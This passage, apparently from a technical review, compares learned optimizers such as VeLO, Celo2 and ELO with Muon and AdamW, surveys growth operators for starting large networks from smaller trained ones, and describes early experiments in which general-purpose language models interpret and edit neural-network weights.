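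Results also depended on tuning. With only one setting tried, drawn at random from a fixed list for each optimizer, the expected result over the validation curve was 13.66% worse than the best one with Muon and 7.52% worse with AdamW. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of tuning attempts for each optimizer. The best setting for one network may also not suit another, so *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) searches for a new learning rate for every combination of optimizer, data budget and network size, from 30 million to 600 million weights. As its title indicates, the ranking of the two optimizers after fine-tuning depends on how much data the models had in pretraining.

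A fair comparison between learned and hand-designed optimizers also needs matching learning-rate schedules. The learning rate normally rises briefly at the start of a run and falls towards the end, and an optimizer with a good schedule has an advantage over one with a constant rate that is unrelated to its update rule. The runs have to be long and the networks large, because a rule that works for 2,000 steps on a tiny network may diverge in a longer run or on a larger network. A rule that needs fewer steps can still be the worse choice if each step takes longer or if its running averages don't fit in memory.

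*OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared representative optimizers on language models of 60 million to 1 billion weights and on image classification. No optimizer was best on all criteria, and the rankings changed with model size, text length and task type. A win on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how an optimizer, learned or hand-designed, will perform in large training runs.

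### VeLO on small and large networks

VeLO, the optimizer whose LSTM sets up a tiny network for each weight matrix, is by far the most compute-intensive attempt at a general learned optimizer. Metz and colleagues meta-trained it on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) for about four weeks, using roughly 4,000 TPU-months. Moudgil and colleagues estimate that this is about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

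Metz and colleagues first tested VeLO on 83 small tasks that each take less than an hour on one chip. They ran VeLO once per task, without tuning. They compared it with 15 hand-designed optimizers, each run at 15 learning rates, and with NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, run with 1,000 settings. To match the loss that VeLO reached after 10,000 steps, Adam at its best learning rate needed more steps on all 83 tasks, more than four times as many on about half, and more than 16 times as many on 14%. VeLO also beat the best of the 1,000 NAdamW settings on more than 85% of the tasks.

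The tuning in this test favoured VeLO's competitors, but the tasks resembled those used to meta-train VeLO, and the comparison counted training steps rather than time. The Adam baseline with a tuned learning rate also apparently had no schedule, whereas VeLO had learned one. VeLO takes small steps at first, then larger ones, then smaller ones again, and the loss drops sharply just before the end of the run. Its step sizes for different weight matrices differ by up to a factor of a million. These behaviours are the best evidence that meta-training can find useful behaviour that its designers didn't specify.

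VeLO did worse as the networks grew:

- On vision transformers trained on 900 million images, it matched or beat a heavily tuned Adam up to the "base" size, began to fall behind at about 300 million weights, and was clearly worse at 650 million.
- On a language model with 100 million weights, many runs diverged because the numbers inside the network kept growing. Adding weight decay fixed this, but it also gave VeLO a setting to tune. It then beat a tuned Adafactor, a relative of Adam that needs less memory, when each step used a small batch of text, but not when the batches were very large.
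- On a language model with 8 billion weights, VeLO was unstable even with weight decay. Its loss was worse than that of an untuned Adafactor that processed a quarter as much text per step.

Metz and colleagues put VeLO's limit on network size at about 500 million weights, and Moudgil and colleagues put it at 600 million. Very few of the networks in VeLO's meta-training tasks had even 25 million weights, so it had to extrapolate far beyond the sizes it was mostly trained on.

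VeLO also had trouble with long runs. Metz and colleagues meta-trained it on runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, it was far ahead of the tuned baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but in runs of 200,000 steps or more it did worse than both the baseline and its own shorter runs. It also struggled to continue training from another optimizer's weights, and the loss jumped immediately. This is a serious limitation for language models, which usually go through several more rounds of training after the first.

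### The independent evaluation of VeLO

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, researchers at the University of Edinburgh ran their own tests of VeLO on four tasks from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons: classifying ImageNet photographs, predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans and predicting properties of molecules. They compared it with Adam, NAdam, NAdamW and two forms of gradient descent with momentum, all left at their default settings.

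For each task they set a maximum running time and recorded how good each optimizer's network was after 75% of it. The best of these results became the target, and they then measured how long each optimizer took to reach it. In the scores below, 1 means that the optimizer was the fastest on every task, and 0 that it never reached a target in time:

| Optimizer | Speed on training data | Speed on validation data |
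|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told the run would be 25% shorter | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Gradient descent with momentum (both forms) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adam was the only optimizer to reach all four training targets, and VeLO reached only one. This is surprising because Metz and colleagues had meta-trained VeLO to lower the training loss, and it had matched or beaten the best of 20 tuned Adam runs on five of the six MLCommons tasks they tested. The Edinburgh researchers suggest that Adam's default schedule may be better than anything the 20-run search found.

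VeLO did better on validation data, where it reached three of the four targets, more than any other optimizer. The researchers attribute part of this to overfitting. On several of the tasks, networks that fit the training data too closely do worse on new data, so an optimizer that fits the training data less well can score higher on validation data. VeLO's steps can also take longer, so it completes fewer in the time allowed, which has an effect similar to stopping training early. Based on the times they report, a VeLO step took about 39% longer than a NAdamW step on click prediction and about 18% longer than a step of gradient descent with momentum on ImageNet. On the other two tasks, the step times were almost the same.

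The researchers also tested the claim that VeLO needs no tuning and found that the run length it requires as an input was worth tuning. When they gave it the true length, it reached the training target on molecules but not on clicks. When they gave it 75% of the true length, the results were reversed.

Four tasks is a small sample, and VeLO's validation results are better than the paper's summary suggests. But VeLO didn't win consistently, even though untuned baselines should have made the comparison easier for it. VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months to train, and to justify that compute it would have to clearly outperform hand-designed optimizers on new tasks, which it didn't do on these four.

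### Celo2 after 4.5 GPU-hours

Meta-training the learned optimizer Celo2 on tiny images took only 4.5 GPU-hours. Moudgil and colleagues then used Celo2 to train language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion weights. By their count, the largest is a million times bigger than the meta-training tasks. Training was stable for all three, and they report that Celo2 outperformed AdamW and VeLO.

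The comparison with AdamW looks fair. The search for Celo2 covered seven learning rates and three values of weight decay. AdamW was tuned over the same weight-decay values and used learning rates from earlier work, which had found them with larger searches (13 learning rates for the smallest model, for example). Celo2 needs the tuning, since its best learning rate was about 23 times lower for the largest model than for the smallest. AdamW's was about 100 times lower, so Celo2 is no worse in this respect.

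Celo2 also performed well on longer runs and different kinds of task. When it trained a vision transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any run in its meta-training, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps. On three Atari games it did about as well as a tuned AdamW, while VeLO plateaued at much lower scores.

The comparison with Muon is the most informative, because one version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in replacing momentum, a running average of past gradients, with a small meta-trained network. On the 124-million-weight model, this version ended with a validation loss of 3.35588 and Muon with 3.35636. The default Celo2 ended at 3.36785. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but a final difference of 0.0005 is negligible. At this size, the meta-trained network did about as well as momentum.

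Celo2 also needs more memory. It stores about five numbers per weight, compared with three for Adam and two for Muon in the hidden layers, because it keeps three running averages of the gradient where Adam keeps one. For 1.3 billion weights in 32-bit precision, Celo2 takes about 10 GB more than Adam. Its run time is 1.3 times Adam's, but it is as fast as Adam without the orthogonalization step, which Muon also needs.

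### ELO against AdamW and Muon

ELO is the meta-training method that resumes from saved states and at first imitates a hand-designed optimizer. Huang and colleagues used it to meta-train Celo2, which took 6 hours and 25 minutes on one H100 GPU, and tested the resulting optimizer on language models of the same three sizes. They tried seven learning rates for each optimizer and tuned its weight decay on the 124-million-weight model.

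| Language model | Training text | Steps | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million weights | 0.6 billion tokens | 18,311 | ELO version of Celo2 |
| 124 million weights | 2.5 billion tokens | 19,074 | ELO version of Celo2 |
| 1.3 billion weights | about 10 billion tokens | 19,274 | Muon |

The ELO version was substantially better than the original Celo2 at all three model sizes, and Huang and colleagues report that it beat AdamW on every task. It also beat Muon on the two smaller models, but this is weaker evidence because they had chosen some of ELO's settings on those models. Muon did better on the largest model, which they had not used to choose settings. They acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones.

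They also trained two image classifiers from scratch on ImageNet. The figures are the best validation accuracy, averaged over three runs:

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81% | 74.03% |
| Standard learned optimizer, one weight at a time | 65.31% | 32.10% |
| The same, with ELO | 74.08% | 75.15% |
| Celo2 | 75.76% | 75.86% |
| Celo2, with ELO | 76.11% | 76.42% |

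ELO made the standard design work on the vision transformer, where it had previously failed. The best learned optimizer beat AdamW by 0.3 points on the ResNet and 2.4 on the transformer. It also led on ImageNet-V2, a separate set of test photographs, with 64.03% against 63.39% on the ResNet and 63.89% against 61.30% on the transformer. The test did not include Muon.

These results depend on data augmentation, which alters the training images at random (for instance by flipping or cropping them) to keep a network from memorizing them. Learned optimizers did best with six random alterations per image and AdamW with four. Networks trained by the learned optimizers overfitted with four, and AdamW did worse with six. It was fair for Huang and colleagues to give each optimizer the number that suited it, but a user who replaces AdamW with a learned optimizer and changes nothing else may see little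 or no gain.

### What large training runs use

Developers of large language models have been switching to Muon, a hand-designed optimizer, rather than to learned ones. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, cite reports from the Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM-5 teams as examples of its use in production-scale runs. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, adds GLM-4.5 and names DeepSeek-V4 as the DeepSeek model. Moudgil and colleagues, who develop learned optimizers, describe the practical adoption of such optimizers as limited. The two largest networks in the tests above were language models, one with 8 billion weights, on which VeLO was unstable, and one with 1.3 billion, on which Muon beat ELO.

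The usual argument for Muon, which *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) repeats, is that it trains models of several billion weights with about half the compute that AdamW needs. The advantage can look much smaller when AdamW is well tuned. In *AdamW or Muon?*, lucaslingle trained a language model with 4.7 billion weights, trying five learning rates for each optimizer and adjusting the number of steps for Muon. The best validation loss was 2.243 with AdamW and 2.237 with Muon. Such a small difference can still mean a useful saving in compute, since the loss falls very slowly late in training. Muon probably spread because its formula is short, it has a track record on large models, and it needs less memory than Adam, rather than because it wins by a wide margin in every test.

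### Why learned optimizers lag behind

One explanation is that meta-training runs are far too short, at most 2,000 steps for Celo2. *Towards Robust Unroll Generalization in Learned Optimizers* describes this mismatch with real training and, like ELO, uses a buffer of saved states to reach later steps. VeLO's trouble beyond 200,000 steps fits this explanation. But run length can't be the full explanation, because ELO's three language-model runs had almost the same number of steps and Muon pulled ahead only on the largest model.

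The size of the target network therefore looks like the bigger problem, although the largest run also had less text per weight (about 8 tokens instead of 20) and a weight decay chosen on a smaller model. A scaling rule that makes wide and narrow networks train alike may help, with little extra compute. Thérien et al. (*μLO*) meta-trained learned optimizers under this rule. With the same compute, these did much better than optimizers meta-trained without it on networks wider than those in meta-training, and also on networks five times deeper and runs 25 times longer. Huang and colleagues expect that combining such a rule with ELO would help, but they haven't tried it.

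Time per step was a reasonable objection to VeLO but is a weak one to Celo2, which does little that Muon doesn't. The extra memory matters more. For a model with a trillion weights, storing two more 32-bit numbers per weight than Adam does would take an extra 8 terabytes, spread over the machines in the run.

Instability is probably a stronger deterrent than either, though the evidence for this is indirect. A failed run on a small model wastes a few hours, but one on a frontier-scale model can waste an enormous amount of compute, and its developers can't try 21 settings first. Adam has a long record at every size, whereas VeLO has a record of diverging on language models and has no short formula to inspect for the cause. Metz and colleagues themselves describe learned optimizers as often even more inscrutable than hand-designed ones. Moudgil and colleagues responded to the instability by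 making stability their main goal, ahead of performance.

Hand-designed rules have also kept improving. Learned optimizers can use these improvements, as Celo2 did with Muon's orthogonalization, but then the learned part has to beat a stronger formula. Ruan and colleagues list about ten recent variants of Muon. In *IMU-1* (2026), replacing AdamW with one of them, NorMuon, cut the training loss of a small language model from 3.250 to 3.156, and a change to the weight decay lowered it to 3.125. *AF-Muon* (2026) drops the AdamW updates that Muon normally uses for the embeddings. On a language model with about a billion weights, it reached a validation loss of 3.391 after 10 billion tokens, against 3.425 for ordinary Muon. This gain is about 70 times the margin by which the best version of Celo2 beat Muon, though it comes from a single run on a different model.

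## Growth operators: starting a larger network from a smaller trained one

Learned and hand-designed optimizers change how training proceeds, while a growth operator changes where it starts. If Θ_small is the list of a small trained network's weights and Θ_large is the list of starting weights for a larger one, the operator is a function M with

Θ_large = M(Θ_small)

and ordinary training continues from Θ_large. A graph hypernetwork also supplies starting weights, but from an architecture's description alone, whereas a growth operator reuses what one particular network has learned. Most growth operators are fixed copying rules that people wrote by hand, and a few have learned parts.

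### Growth that leaves the output unchanged

Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens introduced Net2Net in 2015. It widens a layer by copying randomly chosen units and dividing a unit's outgoing weights by its number of copies. The enlarged XOR network from the first section follows this rule, with two copies of the first hidden unit that each have an outgoing weight of 0.5. For the input (1, 1), its hidden values are 2, 2 and 1, and its output is 0.5·2 + 0.5·2 − 2·1 = 0, as before.

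Net2Net deepens a network by inserting layers that pass on their input unchanged. In the XOR network, such a layer between the hidden units and the output would have weight rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and biases of 0. ReLU doesn't change the hidden values because they are never negative. Adding a layer that has no effect is easier in a transformer because each block adds its result to the hidden state, so the new block's result only has to be zero.

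Adding new units whose outgoing weights are zero also keeps the output unchanged. For example, the XOR network with the −2 set to −1 outputs 1 for (1, 1) instead of 0, and it still does after adding a third hidden unit with incoming weights 0.5 and 0.3, no bias and an outgoing weight of 0. The new unit's value for (1, 1) is 0.8, so the slope for its outgoing weight is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the first training step makes that weight nonzero. The slopes for its incoming weights are multiplied by the outgoing weight, so they are zero at first and become nonzero after that step. If the incoming weights were also zero, all of the new unit's slopes would be zero and it would never train.

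### Stacking and interpolating layers

The most common operators for deep networks don't preserve the smaller network's output. Stacking turns three trained layers into six by repeating the whole sequence (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3), and interpolation does so by repeating each layer in place (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3).

Duplicating a block raises the loss because the larger network applies the same correction twice. Suppose a network has one block that adds half of its input to the hidden state, so an input of 1 becomes 1.5, the correct output. With two copies of the block, the hidden state goes from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. Training then has to reduce the fraction each block adds from 0.5 to about 0.22 to get back to 1.5.

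Real blocks don't simply repeat one correction, but the loss usually jumps when the network grows, falls faster than it would from random weights, and ends up below that of a randomly initialized network given the same amount of training.

### Growing the optimizer's state

New weights also need values for Adam's two running averages. *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models* (Shen, Walsh and colleagues, 2022) showed that a growth operator should transform these averages along with the weights.

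For example, in the XOR network with the −2 set to −1, the slope for each of the second hidden unit's incoming weights is −2 for the input (1, 1). After the unit is copied, each copy has an outgoing weight of −0.5 instead of −1, so the slopes for its incoming weights are −1. The stored average gradient for these weights should therefore be halved, and the average squared gradient should be divided by four. The slope for each outgoing weight is still 2, so the averages for those weights can be copied unchanged.

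Shen and colleagues found that training became extremely unstable after Adam's averages were set to zero, even though the loss at the moment of growth was unchanged. With Adam's usual settings, the first step after a reset uses 0.1g for the average gradient and 0.001g² for the average squared gradient, where g is the current gradient. Since 0.1g/√(0.001g²) is about 3.2 in magnitude, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves about three times the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. This assumes that the step count carries on, so that Adam no longer corrects for averages that start at zero.

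Shen and colleagues start with a small network because small networks lower the loss with less compute early in training, and they grow it when its progress slows. Restarting the learning-rate schedule after growth caused instability, so they continue from the point in the larger network's schedule at which that network, trained from scratch, would have reached the same loss.

The method was tested on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 768 million weights. Growing the network in two stages, each doubling its depth, saved 30.0% of the compute needed to match a baseline trained for 5,000 steps, 14.5% for a baseline of 10,000 steps and 10.4% for one of 14,000 steps. Each saving equals about 1,450 to 1,500 baseline training steps. Growth seems to save a roughly fixed amount of early training, which is a smaller share of a longer run.

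### LiGO: learning the map

Copying rules don't use the data, so researchers tried learning the map from the small network's weights to the large network's. *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training* (Wang, Panda and colleagues, 2023) presents the LiGO operator, which computes every weight of the large network as a weighted sum of the small network's weights.

An unrestricted map of this kind would be far too big. BERT-Small, a language model with 6 layers and a hidden state of 512 numbers, can be grown into BERT-Base, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers. Even if each layer were a single square matrix, the map would need about 11 trillion entries. LiGO splits it into a width part and a depth part:

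1. **Width.** For each small layer's matrix W, compute B·W·Aᵀ, where A and B are learned 768 by 512 matrices. The result is a 768 by 768 matrix whose rows and columns are weighted sums of the old ones.
2. **Depth.** Build each of the 12 new layers as a weighted sum of the 6 widened layers. This takes a learned table of 12 × 6 = 72 numbers.
3. **Fitting.** Load the resulting weights into the large network, compute the ordinary training loss, and backpropagate into A, B and the table. LiGO does this for 100 steps, while the small network's weights stay fixed.
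4. **Training.** Keep the weights that the map produces, discard the map, and train the large network as usual.

The split reduces the map to about 4.7 million numbers in this simplified example, and LiGO reduces that number further by sharing A and B among many matrices. LiGO is in effect a small linear hypernetwork that takes another network's weights as input.

The copying rules are special cases of LiGO. When two layers grow into four, stacking corresponds to a depth table with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and interpolation to one with rows (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). LiGO can also represent anything in between, and the question is whether 100 steps of fitting find something better than copying.

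On BERT-Base, LiGO reached the loss of a network trained from scratch with 44.7% less compute, compared with 34.1% less for stacking. LiGO saved 22.5% when growing GPT-2 from 117 million to 345 million weights. On DeiT-B, a vision transformer for ImageNet, the larger network had 72% accuracy after the 100 steps of fitting the growth operator, and it needed 55.4% less compute than training from scratch to reach 81%.

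### Mango: linking every weight to every other

LiGO builds a new query matrix only from old query matrices, and does the same for the other types of weight matrix. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Pretrained Models by Multi-linear Operators for Efficient Training*, noticed that attention patterns look alike across layers and even across models of different sizes. Their operator, Mango, therefore builds every new weight from all the old ones.

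Each weight has four coordinates: its matrix within the layer (b), its input position (i), its output position (o) and its layer (l). In its simplest form, Mango has one learned table for each coordinate:

new(b′, i′, o′, l′) = Σ old(b, i, o, l) · S_B(b, b′) · S_I(i, i′) · S_O(o, o′) · S_L(l, l′)

The sum runs over all the old weights. Growing DeiT-S into DeiT-B, which has the same 12 layers but twice the width, takes two 384-by-768 tables and two 12-by-12 tables, about 590,000 numbers in total. Mango is also fitted with 100 training steps.

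Both teams compared their operators with stacking and with bert2BERT, a fixed operator from 2021 that adapts Net2Net to transformers. The figures are the compute saved relative to training from scratch:

| Target network | Test run by | Stacking | bert2BERT | LiGO | Mango |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | Wang, Panda and colleagues | 23.8% | 40.8% | 55.4% | – |
| DeiT-B | Pan and colleagues | 12.6% | 64.4% | 55.7% | 76.4% |
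| BERT-Base | Wang, Panda and colleagues | 34.1% | 29.0% | 44.7% | – |
| BERT-Base | Pan and colleagues | 29.5% | 35.6% | 33.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-Base | Pan and colleagues | – | 43.2% | 38.1% | 59.9% |

Each team's method came first in its own tests. LiGO beat bert2BERT in its developers' tests but lost to it in all three of Pan and colleagues' tests, so it was already unclear in 2023 whether learned operators were better than fixed ones.

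The savings also leave out the compute for training the small network. DeiT-S has a quarter of DeiT-B's weights, so training it for the same number of epochs takes about a quarter of the compute. Including this would cut Mango's saving on DeiT-B from 76% to about half. Leaving it out is reasonable if someone has already trained the small network for another purpose, but not if it was trained only to be grown.

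### Copying against learned maps in language models

*Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) has the most useful comparison of growth operators on language models. It starts with models of 400 million weights trained on 10 billion tokens, grows them to 1.1 billion weights in eight ways, and trains them on another 97.5 billion tokens. The baseline is a model of the same final size trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, which takes about as much compute as growing a model, including the small model's training.

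The speedup is how much more compute the baseline needs to reach the same loss. A speedup of 49.1% means the baseline needs 1.491 times as much, which is a saving of 33%. These figures are therefore not directly comparable with the savings in the previous table.

| How the new weights start | Growing deeper | Growing wider |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of trained weights | 49.1% | −0.7% |
| Learned map | 48.6% | −15.4% |
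| Zeros | 46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random values | −25.7% | −13.8% |

Stacking was the best of the eight operators, and the learned map was almost as good for adding depth. None of the operators helped for adding width. After training, the stacked model averaged 52.8% on standard benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for the learned map and 50.1% for the baseline.

Stacking also sped up training for larger models. A model with 7 billion weights reached the baseline's loss after 194 billion tokens instead of 300 billion. The small model needs some training first, since stacking layers with random weights did no better than training from scratch. But 1 billion tokens were enough for a clear speedup.

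Stacking performed best even though it changes the network's output, which Net2Net and staged training were designed to avoid. The group tested whether preserving the output matters by mixing 20% random noise into the weights added by an operator that preserves it exactly. After 40 billion tokens, the noisy version was slightly better, so starting with the small network's loss is evidently not what makes later training fast.

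### Growth from zero or one layer

In *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, Bu (2025) grew a 60-layer language model with 7 billion weights from a model with one layer or none. A zero-layer model has only embeddings and an output layer, so it can do little more than predict the next word from the current one.

Bu trained the small model for 80% of the steps, then added the missing layers with random weights and trained the full model for the remaining 20%. Compute per step is roughly proportional to the number of weights. Starting from the model with no layers, which has 0.15 billion weights, the run averages 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 7 = 1.52 billion weights per step instead of 7 billion, or 4.6 times less compute, which Bu rounds to five. The final validation loss was within 0.2% of that of a 7-billion-weight model trained at full size throughout for the same number of steps.

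The small model's training helped the grown model, even though the loss jumped so much at the moment of growth that this training looked wasted. Bu trained the full model from scratch for only the last 20% of the steps, with the same type of learning-rate schedule, and that model ended with a clearly higher loss than the grown one.

This appears to contradict *Stacking Your Transformers*, where a one-layer starting model did worse than the baseline and random new layers slowed training. The training recipes differ in several ways, but Bu's evidence suggests that the learning rate explains the discrepancy. Bu keeps it constant until the last 10% of the run, so new layers can still learn quickly when added late. With the more common cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually, a 12-layer model grown from no layers caught up only if growth happened before about the midpoint of the run.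 With the constant rate, growth could happen about 80% of the way through. Bu also used a variant of Muon, and the earlier paper didn't test that optimizer with this schedule.

Bu's speedup is the largest in this section, but it comes from one group, which tested only models of at most 7 billion weights trained on a single collection of web text. It would need to be repeated at a larger scale before a developer could rely on it.

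### Growing mixture-of-experts models

Most of the largest recent models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so only a fraction of the weights is active at a time.

LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, has 560 billion weights, with about 27 billion active per token on average. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan trained a 14-layer version on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked two copies to get the final 28 layers. The company carried over the training state, including the learning-rate schedule, and went on to train on more than 20 trillion tokens.

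This is the largest network in this section. Its training run succeeded with stacking, but that doesn't show how much stacking helped. Meituan compared stacking with random starting weights on a much smaller model, with 6 billion active weights. The stacked model's loss first rose and then fell below the baseline's. Meituan conjectures that the small model supplies better starting weights and that growth may also act as a form of regularization.

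**From 17 to 70 billion weights.** LongCat-Flash was grown early in its training, but Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, studied how to grow a model that has already finished most of its training. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, doubled its layers from 28 to 56, and trained it on another 300 billion tokens. They then doubled the experts per layer from 96 to 192, which brought the model to 70 billion weights, and trained it on 100 billion more tokens.

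The final model averaged 64.2% on a set of benchmarks. A model trained from scratch scored 6.2 points lower, which gives the paper's headline gain of 10.6%. But that baseline got only as much compute as the grown model used after growth, so the comparison left out the compute used to train the 17-billion-weight model. In a fairer comparison, the 17-billion-weight model continued training until it had used the same total compute as the grown model, and the grown model scored 3.0 points higher.

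The paper also found that interpolation works better than stacking for well-trained models. The average size of their weights rises steadily from the early layers to the late ones. Stacking puts a copy of the first layer after the last one, and the drop in weight size there was about ten times the normal difference between neighbouring layers. Interpolation keeps the rise smooth. The two methods began to differ at about 20 training tokens per active weight, a common estimate of the most efficient amount of training.

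This agrees with Bu's finding that the two methods were almost indistinguishable on small language models. It also agrees with LongCat-Flash's use of stacking. The 14-layer version of LongCat-Flash had roughly 13 billion active weights, so the threshold would be around 270 billion tokens, well above the tens of billions it had been trained on.

Wang, Ding and colleagues created new experts by copying existing ones and adding noise of about 1% of the weights' normal spread. Models with noisy copies scored about one point higher on benchmarks than models with exact copies, probably because identical experts receive identical gradients and can't specialize. New experts with random weights did much worse.

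To train a large model on very little hardware, Shravan (2026, *Reversible Foundations*) grew a dense model with about 2 billion weights into mixture-of-experts models with 5, 9 and finally 120 billion weights, all on single machines with eight GPUs.

Shravan grew the 5-billion-weight model into the 9-billion-weight one by extending it from 8 layers to 20. He repeated the layers in the order 1–8, 1–4, 1–8 so that the new model ends on the same layer as the old one. An alternative that ended on layer 4 had a slightly lower loss in a short test (3.66 against 3.74), but Shravan rejected it because the output layer had learned to read the hidden states of layer 8 and had never received those of layer 4. Copying rules usually leave out this kind of dependence between layers. No one tested the choice in a longer run.

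The 120-billion-weight model is weak evidence for growth itself. Its experts hold more than 100 billion weights, but these stay compressed while training changes only 2.26 billion weights in low-rank adapters on top of them. The report gives no benchmark scores and no comparison with a model trained from scratch. Shravan calls growth an "open secret" that many laboratories use without publishing the details, so published cases may understate how common it is.

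### A better network or only a cheaper one

The grown network usually performs about as well as one trained from scratch for the full length, and it takes less compute to train. DeiT-B grown with LiGO reached 81.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 81.1% from scratch, but the two performed nearly the same after fine-tuning on five other image datasets. Bu's grown models had losses equal to or slightly above those of models trained for the full length.

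With equal total compute, growth can give a better network because the compute it saves goes into more training. The stacked 1.1-billion-weight model had a final loss of 2.151, compared with 2.204 for its baseline. Wang, Ding and colleagues found a smaller effect when growing a mixture-of-experts model from 3 to 6 billion weights. When the total included the compute for training the small model, the grown models matched the baseline or were slightly better, but those grown very late were worse because they had too little compute left.

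The advantage shrinks in long runs, as it did for Shen and colleagues. In *Stacking Your Transformers*, a 410-million-weight model had a speedup of 53.1% when the baseline had trained on 400 billion tokens and 31.0% at 700 billion. The saving grew from about 139 billion to 166 billion tokens, much more slowly than the run. The group fitted a curve to the difference in loss and predicts that a gain will remain after 8 trillion tokens, but that is more than ten times as long as the run they measured.

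If LongCat-Flash saved a similar number of tokens, the saving would be less than 1% of its 20 trillion tokens. The saving could well be larger for a much bigger model, but nobody has published a measurement. Even so, growing a model early in a very long run probably saves a much smaller share of the compute than short experiments suggest.

### Why copying displaced learned maps

None of the three recent mixture-of-experts projects used a learned map. Meituan doesn't explain why it chose stacking, but evidence from smaller models suggests several reasons.

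In the one direct test on a language model with more than a billion weights, the learned map did no better than stacking, scoring 48.6% against 49.1%. The best evidence for a learned map is an older result on BERT. When Wang, Panda and colleagues grew a BERT model from 6 to 12 layers without changing its width, LiGO saved 51.7% of the compute, more than stacking or interpolation did.

Depth growth also leaves little for a map to learn. For LongCat-Flash's step from 14 to 28 layers, LiGO's depth table would have 28 × 14 = 392 numbers, and stacking is already a reasonable way to set them. The width part has far more to learn, but no width-growth operator sped up language-model training in *Stacking Your Transformers*.

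Fitting a map mainly lowers the loss at the start, which seems to matter little later in training. LiGO's BERT-Base converged equally fast whether the map was fitted for 100 or 1,000 steps. Pan and colleagues found that larger versions of Mango gave the new network a higher starting accuracy but the same final saving. Stacking starts with a higher loss than either method, but it needs no fitting run, no extra code for a large distributed model and no map settings to choose.

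## General-purpose language models that read and write weights

Since November 2026, researchers have been giving ordinary commercial language models another network's weights and asking, in plain English, what the network does, how to repair it, or what weights a new one should have. Unlike the readers in *Weight Oracles*, these models had no special training for such questions. Takehi and colleagues, four researchers at MIT, started this work on 2 November with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and called it weight-space programming.

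Astra usually received the weights as text. Each line lists one unit's weights to every unit in the next layer, and the biases follow on a separate line. In this format the XOR network takes six lines: "1 1" for each input, "0 −1" for the hidden biases, "1" and "−2" for the hidden units' outgoing weights, and "0" for the output bias.

Astra's access varied across the eight experiments. In some, it had to answer in a single reply without a calculator. In the larger ones, it had a Python session and a limited number of "forward passes", each of which covered a whole batch of games or practice problems.

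| Group | Task | What Astra received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Name the game that each of four networks plays | Weights as text, labelled inputs, no tools | 4 of 4 |
| Reading | Name the shape that each of three image generators draws | Weights as text | 3 of 3 |
| Reading | Name the training language of three text models and find their copying heads | The four middle blocks only | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts, heads exact in all 3 models |
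| Reading | Find the flattering model in a pair | Weights, then also attention patterns | 0 of 4 attempts, then 3 of 3 pairs |
| Fixing | Repair a driving network that always fails | Weights, one reply, no tools | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Fixing | Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | Python session, up to 50 batches of problems | MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Writing | Write networks for three simple games | Rules and source code, one reply | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
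| Writing | Write a network that plays Go on a small board | Python session, up to 50 batches of games | Beat a trained network of the same size |

The MIT group released the complete logs, and two follow-up papers appeared the same month. Subham Kundu's *Same Fix, Different Weights* repeated all eight experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, used the same model but examined only its reading of weights.

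### Naming what a network learned

Identifying the games that the game-playing networks play doesn't seem to require a model as strong as Astra. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, ran the MIT group's prompts on an open model with 27 billion weights. It named Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each. The labelled inputs help. According to Maier, Astra explained its Breakout answer by saying that the weights for "agent" lie along the bottom row, so the agent is a paddle.

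Kundu made the task harder. His four networks play Atari games, and their inputs are the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which have no layout that could be turned into a picture. All four have the same shape, each with 13,586 weights. He wrote the grading rules before the first call to Claude, gave it five attempts per network, and mixed in untrained networks.

Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts, compared with about 5 expected from guessing among the four games. It was right every time on Pong and Freeway, four times out of five on Breakout, and never on Ms. Pac-Man. For Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, it noticed that every action that includes "up" had a large positive bias. For Pong and Breakout, it found the memory bytes with the largest outgoing weights, then matched them to published lists it remembered of what each byte stores. Kundu checked the bytes and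 confirmed they were the right ones. Claude therefore used the weights to find which inputs mattered, but it needed prior knowledge to identify those inputs.

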